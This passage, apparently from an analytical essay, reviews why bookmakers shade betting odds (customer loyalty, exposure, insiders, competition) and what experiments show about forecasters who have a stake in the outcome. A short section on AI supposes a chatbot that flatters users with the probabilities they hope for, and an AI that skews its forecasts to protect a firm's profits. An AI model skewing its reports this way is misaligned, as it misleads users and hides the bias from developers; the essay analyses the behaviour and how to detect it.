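which is highest when *u* is the square root of *p*. On an even match, a risk-neutral bookmaker charges about 71p for either side. That is a huge margin, because the model has no rival bookmakers. The number of bets already taken doesn't appear in the formula. A risk-neutral bookmaker ignores them, since no new price can change what it expects to pay on old bets.

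A risk-averse bookmaker sets prices with the bets it has already taken in mind. Lorig and colleagues give a pricing equation for a bookmaker with exponential utility, which simplifies just before betting closes. The best price is then still a square root, but of an adjusted probability. In a two-player match, the bookmaker finds this probability by adjusting its believed odds on a player for how much an extra pound would be worth to it if that player won, just as the homeowner on the river bank adjusted her odds on a flood.

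Suppose customers have bet so heavily on player A that an extra pound would be worth 1.5 times as much to the bookmaker if A won as if B won. If the bookmaker rates the match as even, its adjusted probability that A wins is 60%. It raises the price on A from 71p to 77p and lowers the price on B from 71p to 63p. Rescaling the prices to add up to 100% gives A a 55% chance, although the bookmaker's estimate is still 50%. The new prices discourage further bets on A and attract bets on B, but reduce the bookmaker's expected profit.

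The most cautious bookmaker wants a guarantee that it won't lose, whatever its customers do and whoever wins. *Optimal Online Bookmaking for Binary Games* (Bhatt, Ordentlich and Sabag, 2025) gives its best strategy for two outcomes, and *Optimal Online Bookmaking for Any Number of Outcomes* (Tal and Sabag, 2025) extends it to more. This bookmaker needs no estimate of the event's probability. If it expects 100 equal bets on a tennis match, it opens with the same odds on both players, even if one is a champion and the other an amateur. After one bet on player A, its rescaled probability for A is 54.5%. Later odds also depend only on the bets so far and the number still to come.

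The bookmaker can guarantee against a loss with a surprisingly small margin. With *T* bets of £1 on two outcomes, it is enough for the implied probabilities to add up to at least 1 + 1/√*T*, which is 1.10 for 100 bets and 1.01 for 10,000. Any accuracy in the odds, though, comes entirely from the customers.

If bookmakers shade their odds because of their exposure, two bookmakers with the same estimate but different bets on their books should quote different odds, and a large bet should move the price even if the bettor knows nothing. The effect of a large bet is hard to test because bookmakers also learn from bets. When a price rises after heavy betting, the bookmaker may have revised the estimate rather than tried to limit losses.

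Whelan (2024), in *On Estimates of Insider Trading in Sports Betting*, describes "sharp" bookmakers, such as Pinnacle, that accept successful gamblers as customers and change their odds more readily in response to those gamblers' bets. These bookmakers seem to be learning from the bets, because a bookmaker concerned only with its exposure would react the same way to £1,000 from an expert as to £1,000 from a novice.

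### Customers who know more

Stable staff may know that a horse that has never raced is unusually fast. In *Prices of State Contingent Claims with Insider Traders, and the Favourite-Longshot Bias* (1992), the economist Hyun Song Shin argued that bookmakers shade their odds to limit their losses to such insiders. In Whelan's account of the model, a fraction *z* of the money comes from insiders who know the winner. Each of the other customers is certain that a particular horse will win, and the share of them backing each horse equals its true chance of winning. The bookmaker knows these true chances but can't identify the insiders, and competition caps the sum of the probabilities implied by its odds.

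If a competitor with probability *p* wins, the bookmaker has to pay all the insiders as well as the ordinary customers who picked that competitor. Their combined share of the money is *z* + (1 − *z*)*p*. Multiplying that share by *p*, the chance of having to pay them, gives *zp* + (1 − *z*)*p*². The bookmaker minimizes its expected payout by making each implied probability proportional to the square root of this quantity. Without insiders, the square root is *p*, and the odds reflect the bookmaker's estimates apart from the margin.

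The table shows the effect of 5% insiders when the implied probabilities add up to 1.05.

| | True chance | Odds without insiders | Odds with insiders | Average loss on a £1 bet by someone who isn't an insider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite | 90% | 1.06 | 1.08 | 2.8p |
| Outsider | 10% | 9.52 | 8.09 | 19.1p |

Without insiders, both bets would lose 4.8p on average. The outsider's odds shorten because few ordinary customers back it. If it wins, insiders hold about 34% of the winning money, and each pound they bet returns about eight. If the favourite wins, they hold about 6%.

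This pattern, in which bets on outsiders lose more on average than bets on favourites, is called the *favourite-longshot bias*. Researchers have found it in horse racing, football, tennis and other sports. Rescaling the odds in the table gives the outsider an 11.8% chance instead of 10%. *Optimal Betting Odds against Insider Traders* (Shin, 1991) presents an earlier model that produces a stronger bias. In that model the ratio of two prices is the square root of the ratio of the probabilities, so the prices for an 80–20 contest imply chances of about 67% and 33%.

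The bias by itself is weak evidence of insiders. Researchers have used Shin's later model to estimate the insiders' share of the money from odds alone, and Whelan finds that this method implies 3% to 6% in professional tennis and European football. But the method assumes that bookmakers pay out everything they take in, so it counts their ordinary profit as insiders' winnings. If a bookmaker with no insider customers quotes equal odds on an even match, with implied probabilities adding up to 1.05, the method estimates that 5% of the money comes from insiders. In Whelan's data, the estimates for individual matches correlate with the bookmaker's margin at 0.99 in football and 0.97 in tennis.

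A more direct test compares the money with the results. Dmochowski (2026), in *The Profit-Bias Identity in Sports Betting*, drops Levitt's assumption that the split of bets is unrelated to who wins. The bookmaker's expected profit then has an additional term, which is negative if teams attract more money in the games where they go on to cover the spread. Suppose every spread is exactly right, but home teams attract 52% of the money when they cover and 48% when they don't. The bookmaker's profit falls from 4.5% of the money staked to 0.7%. (The 4.5% is the same commission as Levitt's 5%, because he leaves the extra 10 that a bettor risks on each 100 out of the total.)

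Insiders, unlike loyal fans, should produce this pattern. Dmochowski separated 1,139 baseball games by which side the bookmaker favoured and found no sign of it. The same games don't support Levitt's explanation either, since customers strongly preferred favourites but Dmochowski detected no matching shading.

Insiders have more scope in horse racing. In *Optimal Determination of Bookmakers' Betting Odds*, Fingleton and Waldron applied a model that allows for insiders, risk aversion and limited competition to 1,696 Irish races from 1993. They estimated that insiders placed between 3.1% and 3.7% of the bets and that the bookmakers were extremely risk-averse. If so, the bookmakers had at least two reasons to shade their odds in these races.

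### Competition and disagreement

Odds can also be biased when there are no insiders and customers are right on average. Disagreement among customers is enough to bias them if bookmakers either dislike risk or face little competition. When bookmakers are risk-neutral and compete with one another, disagreement doesn't affect the odds, because a bookmaker that offered worse value on one side would lose the customers betting on that side to a rival.

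*Risk Aversion and Favourite-Longshot Bias in a Competitive Fixed-Odds Betting Market* (Whelan, 2023) models competing bookmakers who are risk-averse. Suppose a favourite has an 80% chance of winning, customers' estimates of that chance are spread evenly between 75% and 85%, and bookmakers need 5% of stakes to cover their costs and profit. Without adjusting for risk, a bookmaker would offer odds of 1.19 on the favourite and 4.75 on the outsider. Then 8% of potential customers would back the favourite and 39% would back the outsider, because the margin raises the break-even probability by about four percentage points for the favourite but only one for the outsider. From 100 potential customers with £1 each, the bookmaker would take about £47 in stakes and pay out £9 if the favourite wins or £188 if the outsider does.

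To remove that risk entirely, bookmakers would quote odds of 1.23 on the favourite and 4.18 on the outsider. These odds imply a 77.3% chance that the favourite wins, after rescaling the two probabilities to sum to 100%. Whelan calculates that bookmakers with realistic risk aversion would quote odds close to these. He argues that the result also holds for a bookmaker that takes bets on many events. But the variance of an average shrinks as independent events are added, so a large firm would need much stronger risk aversion to behave this way. Levitt considers the total risk minimal for a bookmaker that takes bets on many games.

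*Disagreement and Market Structure in Betting Markets* (Hegarty and Whelan, 2023) derives a similar bias from a model of a risk-neutral monopolist. In its example, the favourite has a 70% chance of winning, and bettors' estimates of that chance are spread evenly between 60% and 80%. At fair odds of 1.43 and 3.33, half of the potential customers back each side. If the bookmaker cuts both odds by 10%, 11% still back the favourite and 33% back the outsider. Because the outsider's supporters are less sensitive to price, a monopolist sets a larger margin on the outsider.

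Without costs, the monopolist's best odds are 1/√[*p*(*p* + *σ*)], where *p* is the outcome's probability and *σ* is half the width of the range of beliefs. For an 80–20 contest with *σ* at 10 percentage points, the odds are 1.18 and 4.08, which are 6% and 18% worse than fair. Rescaling the implied probabilities to sum to 100% gives the favourite 77.6%, almost the same as the 77.3% from Whelan's cautious competitors. A reader could not tell from either figure whether the bookmaker feared losing money or was overcharging its less price-sensitive customers.

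Disagreement among customers can distort the odds even when a match is evenly balanced. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a bookmaker gives A a 50% chance, and so do its customers on average. Half of the customers favour A, and their estimates of A's chance are spread evenly from 50% to 100%. The other half favour B and put B's chance between 65% and 85%. The bookmaker's best prices are 71p on A and 63p on B, which imply a 52.7% chance for A when rescaled to add up to 100%. The bookmaker charges more for A because some of A's supporters are nearly certain and will pay almost the full payout for a bet.

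Hegarty and Whelan's account makes two predictions that risk aversion doesn't. First, the bias should disappear where bookmakers compete on price. Second, in football matches between similar teams, a monopolist should take a smaller cut from bets on draws, however risky those bets are, because customers disagree less about the chance of a draw than about which team will win. Both predictions fit Hegarty and Whelan's data on 84,230 European matches, in which the bias appears in ordinary retail odds but not in the more competitive market for handicap bets.

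### What each reason means for AI

| Reason for shading | Kind of stake | What determines the direction |
|---|---|---|
| Customers favour one side | Audience gain | What the customers believe |
| Bets already taken | Outside payoff, with risk aversion | Which result would hurt the bookmaker most |
| Better-informed customers | Audience gain, in the form of a loss to avoid | Which outcomes few ordinary customers back |
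| Little competition | No separate stake, but larger audience gains | Which customers are least sensitive to price |

The two reasons most relevant to AI oracles are customers' preferences and the bookmaker's own exposure. An oracle could shade its forecasts to exploit its readers' preferences or to protect itself. Competition also matters where users can compare several forecasters. Insiders matter less, because AI oracles don't usually take bets against their users.

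A chatbot trained on approval has a stake like that of Levitt's bookmaker. Its errors should depend on who is asking, so the hopeful founder would hear a higher probability of success than a sceptical investor asking about the same startup. The chatbot may move its answer closer to the user's belief than a bookmaker would move a price. The bookmaker has to stop well short of customers' beliefs because they bet only when they think the price is wrong, but a chatbot rewarded for agreement doesn't have that constraint.

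If the AI system in the merger example has a reward that combines its forecasting score with the firm's profits up to a cap, it is more like the bookmaker with too many bets on player A. It would give every reader the same skewed answer, regardless of what they hoped to hear, so comparing its answers to different people would not reveal the skew. A developer would have to change what the system stands to gain or lose from the merger and see whether its answer changed.

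## What bookmakers' records show about shaded odds

To find out whether a bookmaker shades its odds, researchers need to know how much customers bet on each side, but bookmakers seldom publish those figures. A few researchers have obtained them from a betting contest, police evidence and a company that sells online betting data.

The same figures bear on an old dispute about whether bookmakers take risks. If bookmakers normally balanced their books, we could learn little from them about forecasters with a stake in the outcome.

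### Favourites in American football

During the 2001–02 National Football League (NFL) season, an online bookmaker ran a contest with a $250 entry fee. Each week the entrants picked five games against the point spread, and the entrant with the most correct picks at the end of the season won $42,750. Levitt obtained all 19,770 picks by the 285 entrants, together with the spreads and the results.

Favourites received 60.6% of the picks. In the median game, almost two-thirds of the picks were on the same team. Only a fifth of games had a split of 55–45 or closer, compared with the nearly two-thirds expected if entrants had tossed coins. Much of the imbalance was predictable, because entrants were especially likely to pick favourites playing away from home. A bookmaker that wanted balanced picks could have raised the spread on those teams.

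| Team picked | Share of picks in such games | Picks that won |
|---|---|---|
| Visiting favourite | 68.2% | 47.8% |
| Home favourite | 56.1% | 49.1% |
| Visiting underdog | 43.9% | More than 50% |
| Home underdog | 31.8% | 57.7% |

The more popular a type of team was, the less often picks on it won, as expected if the bookmaker shaded the spread against popular teams. (The winning rates for visiting favourites and home underdogs add up to more than 100% because the split of picks varied from game to game.) Levitt estimates that customers with these preferences would win 49.45% of their bets. On the usual terms, where a bettor risks 110 to win 100, that gives the bookmaker a gross margin of 6.16%, compared with 5.0% if customers won exactly half. A drop of about half a percentage point in the customers' winning rate therefore raises gross profit by 23%.

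The 19,770 picks are weaker evidence than they appear, because they cover only 236 games and everyone who picked the same team won or lost together. Over that many games, luck alone can easily move a winning rate three percentage points from 50%. Levitt therefore also checked the results of almost 5,000 games from 1980 to 2001. Visiting favourites covered the spread 46.7% of the time, which is hard to attribute to chance. But there are no betting figures for those years, so the explanation assumes that customers preferred favourites throughout.

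The picks were also not bets. The bookmaker returned all the entry fees as prizes, so it had no money at risk on any pick. Because most of the prize money went to the winner, entrants had some reason to choose teams their rivals avoided, which may have made the picks less lopsided than ordinary betting. Since every pick counted equally, the contest can't show whether a few professional gamblers were placing large bets on the other side.

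Humphreys (2010), in *Prices, Point Spreads and Profits*, analyzed actual bets placed with four online bookmakers on NFL games from 2005 to 2008. On the usual terms, a bookmaker is certain to profit only if each team attracts between 47.6% and 52.4% of the money. In each season, 89% to 93% of games fell outside that range. Humphreys then simulated the bookmakers' returns, assuming customers bet the same total on every game.

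| Season | Favourites that covered | Return if all bets were at the opening spread | Return if all bets were at the closing spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 55% | 4.7% | 3.7% |
| 2006 | 42% | 8.4% | 7.7% |
| 2007 | 51% | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| 2008 | 49% | 6.2% | 5.5% |

A balanced book would have returned 5% every season. The lopsided books beat that clearly in 2006, when favourites did badly, and by less in 2008. Over all four seasons they averaged 5.9% at the opening spreads and 5.5% at the closing spreads. But the return on a single game had a standard deviation of about 37 percentage points, so the four-season average has a standard error of about 1.2 points. The simulations are therefore consistent with both Levitt's estimate of 6.16% and no gain from shading.

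The spreads still predicted results well. Humphreys tested whether the difference in scores matched the spread on average, which would give a regression line with an intercept of zero and a slope of one. At the 5% level, he could reject this only for the closing spreads of 2006. This is weaker evidence against shading than it may seem, because adding half a point to every favourite's spread would lower the slope only to a little over 0.9, and his estimates for the opening spreads ranged from 0.88 to 1.25.

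His data show the number of bets, not the dollars staked, so a few large bets on underdogs could have balanced many small ones on favourites. The data are also averages over four bookmakers, but averaging tends to hide imbalances at individual firms, so it can't explain why so many games looked lopsided.

Rodney Paul and Andrew Weinbach had dollar figures from one of the four firms for the 2006 season. In *Price Setting in the NBA Gambling Market* (2008), they summarize their finding that the money was lopsided too, and that betting against the public whenever at least 70% of the money was on the favourite would have made a profit. But only 42% of favourites covered the spread that season, so almost any strategy of backing underdogs would have worked.

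### Six illegal bookmakers in New York

Strumpf had records of real bets on which bookmakers stood to lose money. The records came from six illegal bookmakers in and around New York who were arrested between 1995 and 2000. The smaller firms took at least $5 million in bets a year, and the largest nearly $200 million.

The largest bookmaker recorded the minute it accepted each bet, so Strumpf could compare its baseball prices with the legal prices in Las Vegas at the same moment and see how the bookmaker's prices changed with its exposure. When it stood to lose $25,000 if a team won, it raised that team's implied probability by only 0.4 percentage points. It reached a position of that size in about a sixth of its bets.

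The customer's identity mattered more. A customer who always bet for the same teams, or always against them, paid about 2.4 percentage points more than one who showed no loyalty. The difference was 3.6 points for a loyal customer who placed a hundred bets during the roughly four weeks of records. The New York Yankees' most loyal backers paid an extra 4.2 cents per dollar bet, almost twice the ordinary commission on baseball. In a recorded conversation at another of the firms, a clerk joked about a customer who kept betting on the New York Knicks without realizing that the boss was charging him four extra points on the spread.

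A bookmaker has to know its customer to price this way. A worse price on the Yankees means a better price on their opponents, so a customer who unexpectedly bet on the opponents would get a bargain. The two smallest firms that Strumpf analysed quoted everyone the same prices, but at least one of them still moved the spread by about one point against New York teams, which it could expect most of its customers to back.

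All these firms took risks, but the largest took the most. On a representative day with about $590,000 in bets, it could have lost up to $210,000 or gained up to $250,000. Its actual weekly results over the four weeks ranged from a loss of about $400,000 to a gain of about $300,000, and it lost roughly half a million dollars in one of the five years for which Strumpf had totals. Yet it never *laid off* a bet, which means reducing its exposure by placing its own bet with another bookmaker. One small firm did so roughly every other day, and a medium-sized one did so once in its single week of records, but neither covered all its large imbalances.

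Strumpf concludes that all three firms were close to risk-neutral. The largest firm's prices fit that conclusion, since they barely responded to the bets it had already taken. The audience gain from its loyal customers moved its prices several times as far as those bets did.

Bookmakers who get arrested may be more reckless than others, and the records cover short periods in one region. Strumpf's method could also miss shading, because it compares illegal bookmakers' prices with those in Las Vegas. If the legal bookmakers there were shading against favourites, an illegal firm's prices would appear neutral if it copied theirs.

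### Popular bets at fair or better odds

Bookmakers don't always shade their odds when betting is lopsided. Paul and Weinbach examined 3,625 games in the National Basketball Association (NBA) between 2004 and 2007, using bet counts from the same four online firms as Humphreys. Favourites attracted 58% of the bets, and an away favourite attracted almost 14 percentage points more of the bets than a home favourite with the same spread. If the bookmakers had shaded as Levitt describes, away favourites should have done worst, but they covered the spread 51.4% of the time.

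Bettors also placed 59% of their bets on the total score being over the bookmaker's figure, but that side won 50.7% of the time. Betting against the public won about half the time, no matter how lopsided the betting was. The only hint of shading was in games where the spread was more than eight points. Underdogs covered the spread in 53.3% of those games, which is weak evidence from one of many subsets.

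Betting was even more lopsided at a German bookmaker. In a 2016 study that Whelan describes, Flepp, Nüesch and Franck obtained the bookmaker's odds and betting volumes for bets on whether a football match would have more than 2.5 goals. About 80% of the money was on "over", perhaps because people don't enjoy watching a match hoping that nobody scores. The average return was the same on both sides, so the bookmaker wasn't charging extra for the popular bet.

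The bookmaker was taking a lot of risk, though. Suppose the odds are 1.90 on each side and customers stake £80 on "over" and £20 on "under". The bookmaker loses £52 if the match has three goals or more, and makes £62 otherwise. If the two results are equally likely, the bookmaker makes £5 on average, the same as it would from a balanced book.

Franck, Verbeek and Nüesch reported in 2011 that bookmakers offered better odds on popular football clubs, which is the opposite of shading. National teams may be different. *National Sentiment and Economic Behavior*, a study of online betting on European football, found that bookmakers systematically mispriced their own country's team. The study attributes the mispricing to domestic customers who overrate the team or bet out of loyalty.

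### How competition could explain the differences

A bookmaker can profit from a popular bet either by charging existing customers more or by offering a better price to attract new ones. Which is more profitable depends on how readily customers compare prices.

Suppose a popular team has a 50% chance of winning, and a bookmaker takes £1,000 on it at odds of 1.90.

| | Odds | Money bet on the team | Average profit |
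|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.90 | £1,000 | £50 |
| Worse odds, and few customers leave | 1.86 | £900 | £63 |
| Better odds, and many customers arrive | 1.94 | £2,000 | £60 |

Only a few Brooklyn bookmakers served each neighbourhood, and they let customers bet on credit, which depended on trust. Loyal fans who didn't look elsewhere paid more. Online, a customer can see dozens of prices at once. If every firm shaded its odds against a popular club, one could win much of the business by shading slightly less, and its rivals would have to follow. That would leave the popular bet at a fair price, as in the German data. If the club's supporters compared prices more carefully than other customers did, competition for them could make the odds on their club even more generous, which is the pattern Franck, Verbeek and Nüesch found.

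Easier access to information seems to have made bookmakers' prices more alike. In the 1970s, New York's illegal bookmakers quoted widely different prices. By the 1990s they could get live Las Vegas odds by pager. Strumpf compared two of them on bets placed in the same hour. After he excluded seven customers who were given personal prices, the two bookmakers' spreads never differed by more than a point.

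Evidence on the favourite-longshot bias supports the role of competition more directly. Whelan and Hegarty's *Market Structure and Prices in Online Betting Markets* (2026) finds this bias in ordinary football odds but not in the more competitive handicap market for the same games. However, this result concerns outsiders, not popular teams.

This explanation fits all the findings, partly because it is so flexible. The studies differ in sport, country, decade and type of bet, so comparing them can't establish that competition made the difference. Competition also doesn't explain why online bookmakers might have shaded NFL spreads but not NBA ones.

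### Do bookmakers balance their books?

Economists long assumed that bookmakers balance their books. A 1994 paper in the *Journal of Finance* described a bookmaker who doesn't want to gamble and so sets a price that makes the commission the same whatever the result. Whelan argues in *The Balanced Book Myth* that this assumption is wrong. He quotes Jay Kornegay, a prominent Las Vegas bookmaker, who calls balancing every game "a little urban legend" and says the aim is to be in "the best possible position to win".

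DraftKings, the second-biggest American sports bookmaker, now publishes how its customers' money is split between the sides of a bet. Whelan shows the split in six markets from two baseball games, which he calls typical, and few are close to even. He says DraftKings wouldn't release these figures if they could help customers beat it, and takes this as a reason to doubt that bookmakers make their money by shading odds against the public. But a customer has to win 52.4% of point-spread bets to make a profit, so DraftKings could shade by a percentage point or two and publish the figures without giving anyone a winning strategy.

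Lists of popular bets look equally unbalanced. Whelan reports that before the 2026 Six Nations rugby tournament, more people on an odds-comparison site backed Wales at 200/1 than Ireland at 15/2. In a balanced book, the team with more money on it would have the shorter odds.

Bookmakers' profits also vary more than they would if they came only from commission. Whelan finds that the weekly margins of the three largest firms in New York State are volatile and tend to move together. BetMGM, one of the three, lost money there in one week of October 2024.

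Bookmakers' results have remained volatile. In the week ending 11 January 2026, revenue at New York's traditional bookmakers was 40% lower than a year earlier (Fortune, 2026). The next week, the state's eight online bookmakers won a record $96 million, or 17.61% of the money bet. The previous record was about $81 million (InGame, 2026). BetMGM kept 0.44% of the money its New York customers bet in February 2024 and 9.09% in February 2025. It lost $4.8 million there on the 2024 Super Bowl and won $4.7 million on the next one (InGame, 2026).

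Favourites won more often in the 2024 NFL season than in any before it, and Fortune (2025) called this a windfall for bettors. Bettors could have had a windfall only if bookmakers had taken more money on favourites than balanced books would allow. But total revenue is weak evidence of this because it includes accumulators, which combine several games and are very hard to balance. A firm could balance its single-game bets on every game and still have bad weeks. The DraftKings splits and the earlier studies are better evidence because they concern individual games.

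However, Paul and Weinbach cite two handbooks on running a sports-betting business that both describe equal betting on both sides as the ideal. According to the handbooks, bookmakers seldom achieve this but often have to move the spread to get closer. Kornegay, too, said that balanced games would be nice "in a perfect world".

*Optimal Pricing in the Online Betting Market* (Montone, 2015) looks for signs of such adjustments. Suppose one bookmaker has unexpectedly taken too many bets on player A, and another has taken too many on player B. If each improves its odds on the less popular player, a customer might find odds of 2.02 on B at the first bookmaker and 2.02 on A at the second. Betting £50 on each player would return £101 whoever wins.

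Montone checked a website for these opportunities twice a day from January to April 2008. He found at least one in each of his 242 checks, with an average return of 1.14%. He found more on weekends and match days, and bookmakers' odds diverged as an event approached. He argues that news or insiders' bets would move all the firms' odds in the same direction, so the divergence must come from firms reacting to their own customers' bets.

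He didn't observe those bets, however, and there are other explanations. More matches take place on weekends, so there are more chances for odds to differ. News about injuries and line-ups also tends to arrive shortly before a match, and if some firms update their odds faster than others, the odds will diverge for a while even if no firm cares about exposure.

Montone's other evidence comes from a 2012 survey of 82 online bookmakers. Margins were about 1.4 percentage points higher in sports where draws are common than in sports with two likely outcomes. A risk-averse bookmaker would charge more for the extra uncertainty, but Shin's model of insider betting also predicts higher margins.

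The records contradict the claim that bookmakers normally balance the bets on each event. They are compatible with the weaker claim that exposure moves odds a little at most firms and a lot when one result could be ruinous. The largest Brooklyn bookmaker adjusted its prices by a fraction of a point, and smaller firms with less cash laid off some of their bets. The betting chains at Ascot, facing tens of millions of pounds in losses on one horse, paid to force its price down.

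The traditional account does fit betting exchanges, which match customers with one another. Levitt mentions an early one, Tradesports, that took no position on games and charged less than 1%. The prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket are also exchanges, and Fortune cites a Citizens Bank estimate that such platforms handle about 5% of the money bet on sports in the United States. An exchange can operate without any exposure of its own, but the professional traders who quote prices on it can't avoid exposure so easily, and they may have the same reasons to shade as a bookmaker.

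### How large the shading is, and what limits it

NFL results scatter around the spread with a standard deviation of about 13 points in Humphreys's data. Moving a spread by one point therefore changes a team's chance of covering by roughly three percentage points. This conversion makes the estimates comparable.

| Popular side of the bet | Source | Shading against it, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
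| NFL favourites, 1980–2001 | Levitt | About 2 |
| NFL visiting favourites, 1980–2001 | Levitt | 3.3 |
| New York teams, at a small illegal bookmaker | Strumpf | About 3 |
| Loyal fans' teams, at the largest illegal bookmaker | Strumpf | 2.4 to 3.6 |
| Teams on which that bookmaker stood to lose $25,000 | Strumpf | 0.4 |
| NBA favourites, 2004–2007 | Paul and Weinbach | 0.7, within the range of chance |
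| More than 2.5 goals, at a German bookmaker | Flepp, Nüesch and Franck | None found |

Where researchers found shading at all, it was usually two or three percentage points. A reader who took the odds at face value would infer a probability of 52% or 53% when the bookmaker believed 50%. Most of these bets were on roughly even contests, so the figures may not apply to very likely or very unlikely events.

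The main limit on shading is that customers can bet on the other side, which becomes profitable on a point spread once the shading exceeds 2.4 points. The shading on visiting favourites exceeded that, and betting against every one of them from 1980 to 2001 would have made a profit of about 1.8% of the money risked. Bettors would have needed many seasons to distinguish such a small profit from luck, which may be why they didn't eliminate it.

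Changing a price after betting has begun carries its own risk. Suppose a bookmaker opens with a favourite at 3 points and later moves the spread to 5. A customer who backed the favourite at 3 can now back the underdog at 5, and wins both bets if the favourite wins by 4. Bookmakers call this being "middled". Paul and Weinbach suggest that fear of it may stop bookmakers from correcting a lopsided book. A price that differs from other firms' prices can also attract too much money to the other side. The largest Brooklyn bookmaker twice had such a rush of bets.

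These limits are weaker when the bookmaker quotes a price privately to someone whose choice it can predict. About 8% of the largest Brooklyn bookmaker's baseball bets were at prices so bad for the customer that the bookmaker could have locked in a profit by offsetting them in Las Vegas. Fewer than 1% were at prices so good that the customer could have locked in a profit the same way. But few customers were loyal enough to overcharge, and those who were mostly placed small bets. Strumpf calculates that personal prices added about 0.3 percentage points to the firm's revenue per dollar bet, compared with an ordinary baseball commission of two to three points.

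## Human forecasters with money or a career at stake

A bookmaker's belief is private, so researchers can only infer shading from results over many games. In an experiment, they can choose an event whose probability they know, pay people to forecast it, and then give them a stake. But the events are artificial and the sums are usually small. Professionals have careers and fortunes at stake, but they seldom reveal what they believed.

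### Forecasting dice rolls

Armantier and Treich ran their experiment in Burkina Faso in 2009, partly because the exchange rate let them offer large rewards. Their 301 participants were current or former university students. Each considered 30 events with probabilities from 3% to 90%, such as two ten-sided dice producing a number from 1 to 25. For each event, they chose one of 149 pairs of payments, with one amount paid if the event happened and the other if it didn't. The pairs followed the quadratic score, so choosing a pair amounted to reporting a probability. A random draw at the end decided which event counted for payment.

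In the control group, the score paid up to 4,000 CFA francs, about $9. Each of the six other groups differed from the control group in one way. Armantier and Treich fitted curves to choices about the ten simplest events, and the table gives the reports those curves imply.

| Group | What changed | 25% event | 70% event | 90% event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing | 31% | 65% | 84% |
| Low stake | Bonus of 2,000 if the event happens | 32% | 61% | 79% |
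| High stake | Bonus of 8,000 if the event happens | 32% | 57% | 74% |
| High payments | Score pays up to 40,000 | 43% | 57% | 67% |
| Hypothetical payments | Same scale, but imaginary, with a flat fee of 3,000 | 27% | 68% | 88% |
| Low betting | 2,000 to keep or bet on the event at odds of 2.00 | 36% | 61% | 78% |
| High betting | 2,000 to keep or bet on the event at odds of 4.00 | 33% | 57% | 73% |

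The bonuses lowered the reported probabilities, as the theory predicts for risk-averse people, but mainly for likely events. They also had less effect than a simple model implies. A forecaster with logarithmic utility who believes an event is 70% likely would report 62% with no bonus, 55% with the low bonus and 42% with the high one. The participants' reports fell from 65% to 57%, a drop of 8 points instead of 20.

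Larger score payments distorted reports more than either bonus did. With a top payment of 40,000 francs, slightly more than a new graduate's average monthly salary, participants gave a 90% event only 67%. Imaginary payments brought reports closer to the true probabilities, but participants made more mistakes. Across the ten simplest events, they put an average of 1.7 neighbouring pairs in the wrong order, compared with 1.1 in the control group. Armantier and Treich suggest not paying forecasters at all if some noise is acceptable. Forecasters then couldn't hedge by using their reports as insurance against a bad outcome, but those with an audience to please would have no reason to be accurate.

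Participants who could bet did not take full advantage of the opportunity. In theory, anyone who bet only part of the money should have reported the probability implied by the odds, which was 50% at the lower odds and 25% at the higher odds. In practice, their reports still varied with the true probability, though less than the control group's did. On likely events, they bet heavily while reporting lower probabilities than the control group. The more they bet on an event, the more they misreported its probability.

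Some of the error had causes other than money. The control group's fitted report for a 90% chance fell from 84% to 76% when the event depended on the sum of the two dice, which is harder to work out. Risk aversion can't explain that drop, because the payments and the true probabilities were the same. Comparing groups on the same dice events holds this difficulty constant, so the effects of the bonuses are more trustworthy than the control group's distance from the truth.

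### Hedging between a game and a forecast

Forecasters' own decisions can also give them a stake in the outcome. Economists often have people play a game and pay them to predict what the other players will do, which lets a cautious player use the prediction to hedge their choice in the game. In *Belief elicitation in experiments* (2010), Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues tested whether players hedge this way.

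In the first game, one player could settle for 10 points each or trust a second player, who could then share (14 points each) or take 17 and leave 7. Sixty students in London, in groups of ten, decided what they would do in each role and predicted how many of the other nine would share. A hedger would trust the second player but predict that few people would share, to get a better prediction score if the trust was misplaced.

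Half of the students earned money from both the game and the prediction. The other half earned money from only one of the two, chosen at random and paid at double the rate, so they couldn't use one to hedge against a bad result in the other. The two groups behaved almost identically. Sixteen of the 30 students who could hedge trusted the other player, as did 17 of the 30 who couldn't. Those who trusted predicted an average of 6.1 and 6.2 sharers, respectively. No one mentioned hedging in the questionnaire afterwards. But the incentive to hedge was weak, since a player with ordinary risk aversion would gain from it only within a narrow range of beliefs.

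The second game, in Copenhagen, gave players an obvious way to hedge. Two players each chose X or Y and earned 14 or 16 points if their choices differed, and nothing if they matched. Each also guessed the other's choice and earned up to 15 points for a confident, correct guess. A player who chose X and confidently guessed that the other would also choose X was sure of at least 15 points.

| | Paid for both tasks | Paid for one task at random |
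|---|---|---|
| Players | 40 | 74 |
| Made choices that fit a full hedge | 13 (33%) | 12 (16%) |
| Described the chance to hedge afterwards | 15 (38%) | 2 (3%) |

The difference in choices is of borderline statistical significance, but the questionnaires leave little doubt that many players understood they could hedge. Some of them didn't hedge, because they expected the other player to do so by choosing X. They chose Y and confidently guessed X. Their guesses were honest, but the chance to hedge had changed the behaviour they were predicting.

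Paying for one task at random didn't get rid of all the choices that looked like hedging. Some players were confused or chose arbitrarily. A few explained that they wanted to be right in exactly one task, which guaranteed them a 50% chance of being paid. They preferred a known chance to relying on their judgement of a stranger.

### Wishful thinking

Someone with a stake may also come to believe what suits them. In *Wishful Thinking*, Mayraz (2011) showed 145 Oxford students charts of past wheat prices and asked them to predict a later price. "Farmers" received more money if the price turned out high, and "Bakers" received more if it turned out low. Both groups also earned a bonus for accuracy. The predictions couldn't affect the price, so no one could profit by exaggerating, and hedging would have led Farmers to predict lower prices than Bakers.

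Farmers predicted higher prices. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in 5,000 experiments. Any hedging would have narrowed the gap, so the true difference in belief may well have been larger.

Raising the maximum accuracy bonus from £1 to £5 did not shrink the gap. This counts against the theory that people allow themselves pleasant beliefs only when mistakes have small consequences. The students who were most confident in their predictions, and those who thought financial markets were predictable, showed more bias than the others. This makes it less likely that the bias came from students who thought the price was unpredictable and wrote down a number they liked.

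Gamblers show something similar. In a 1968 study that Mayraz describes, Knox and Inkster found that people became more confident in a horse once they had bet on it. But a losing horse also reflects badly on its backer's judgement, so pride as well as money could explain that result. The students had no such reason to care about the price of wheat.

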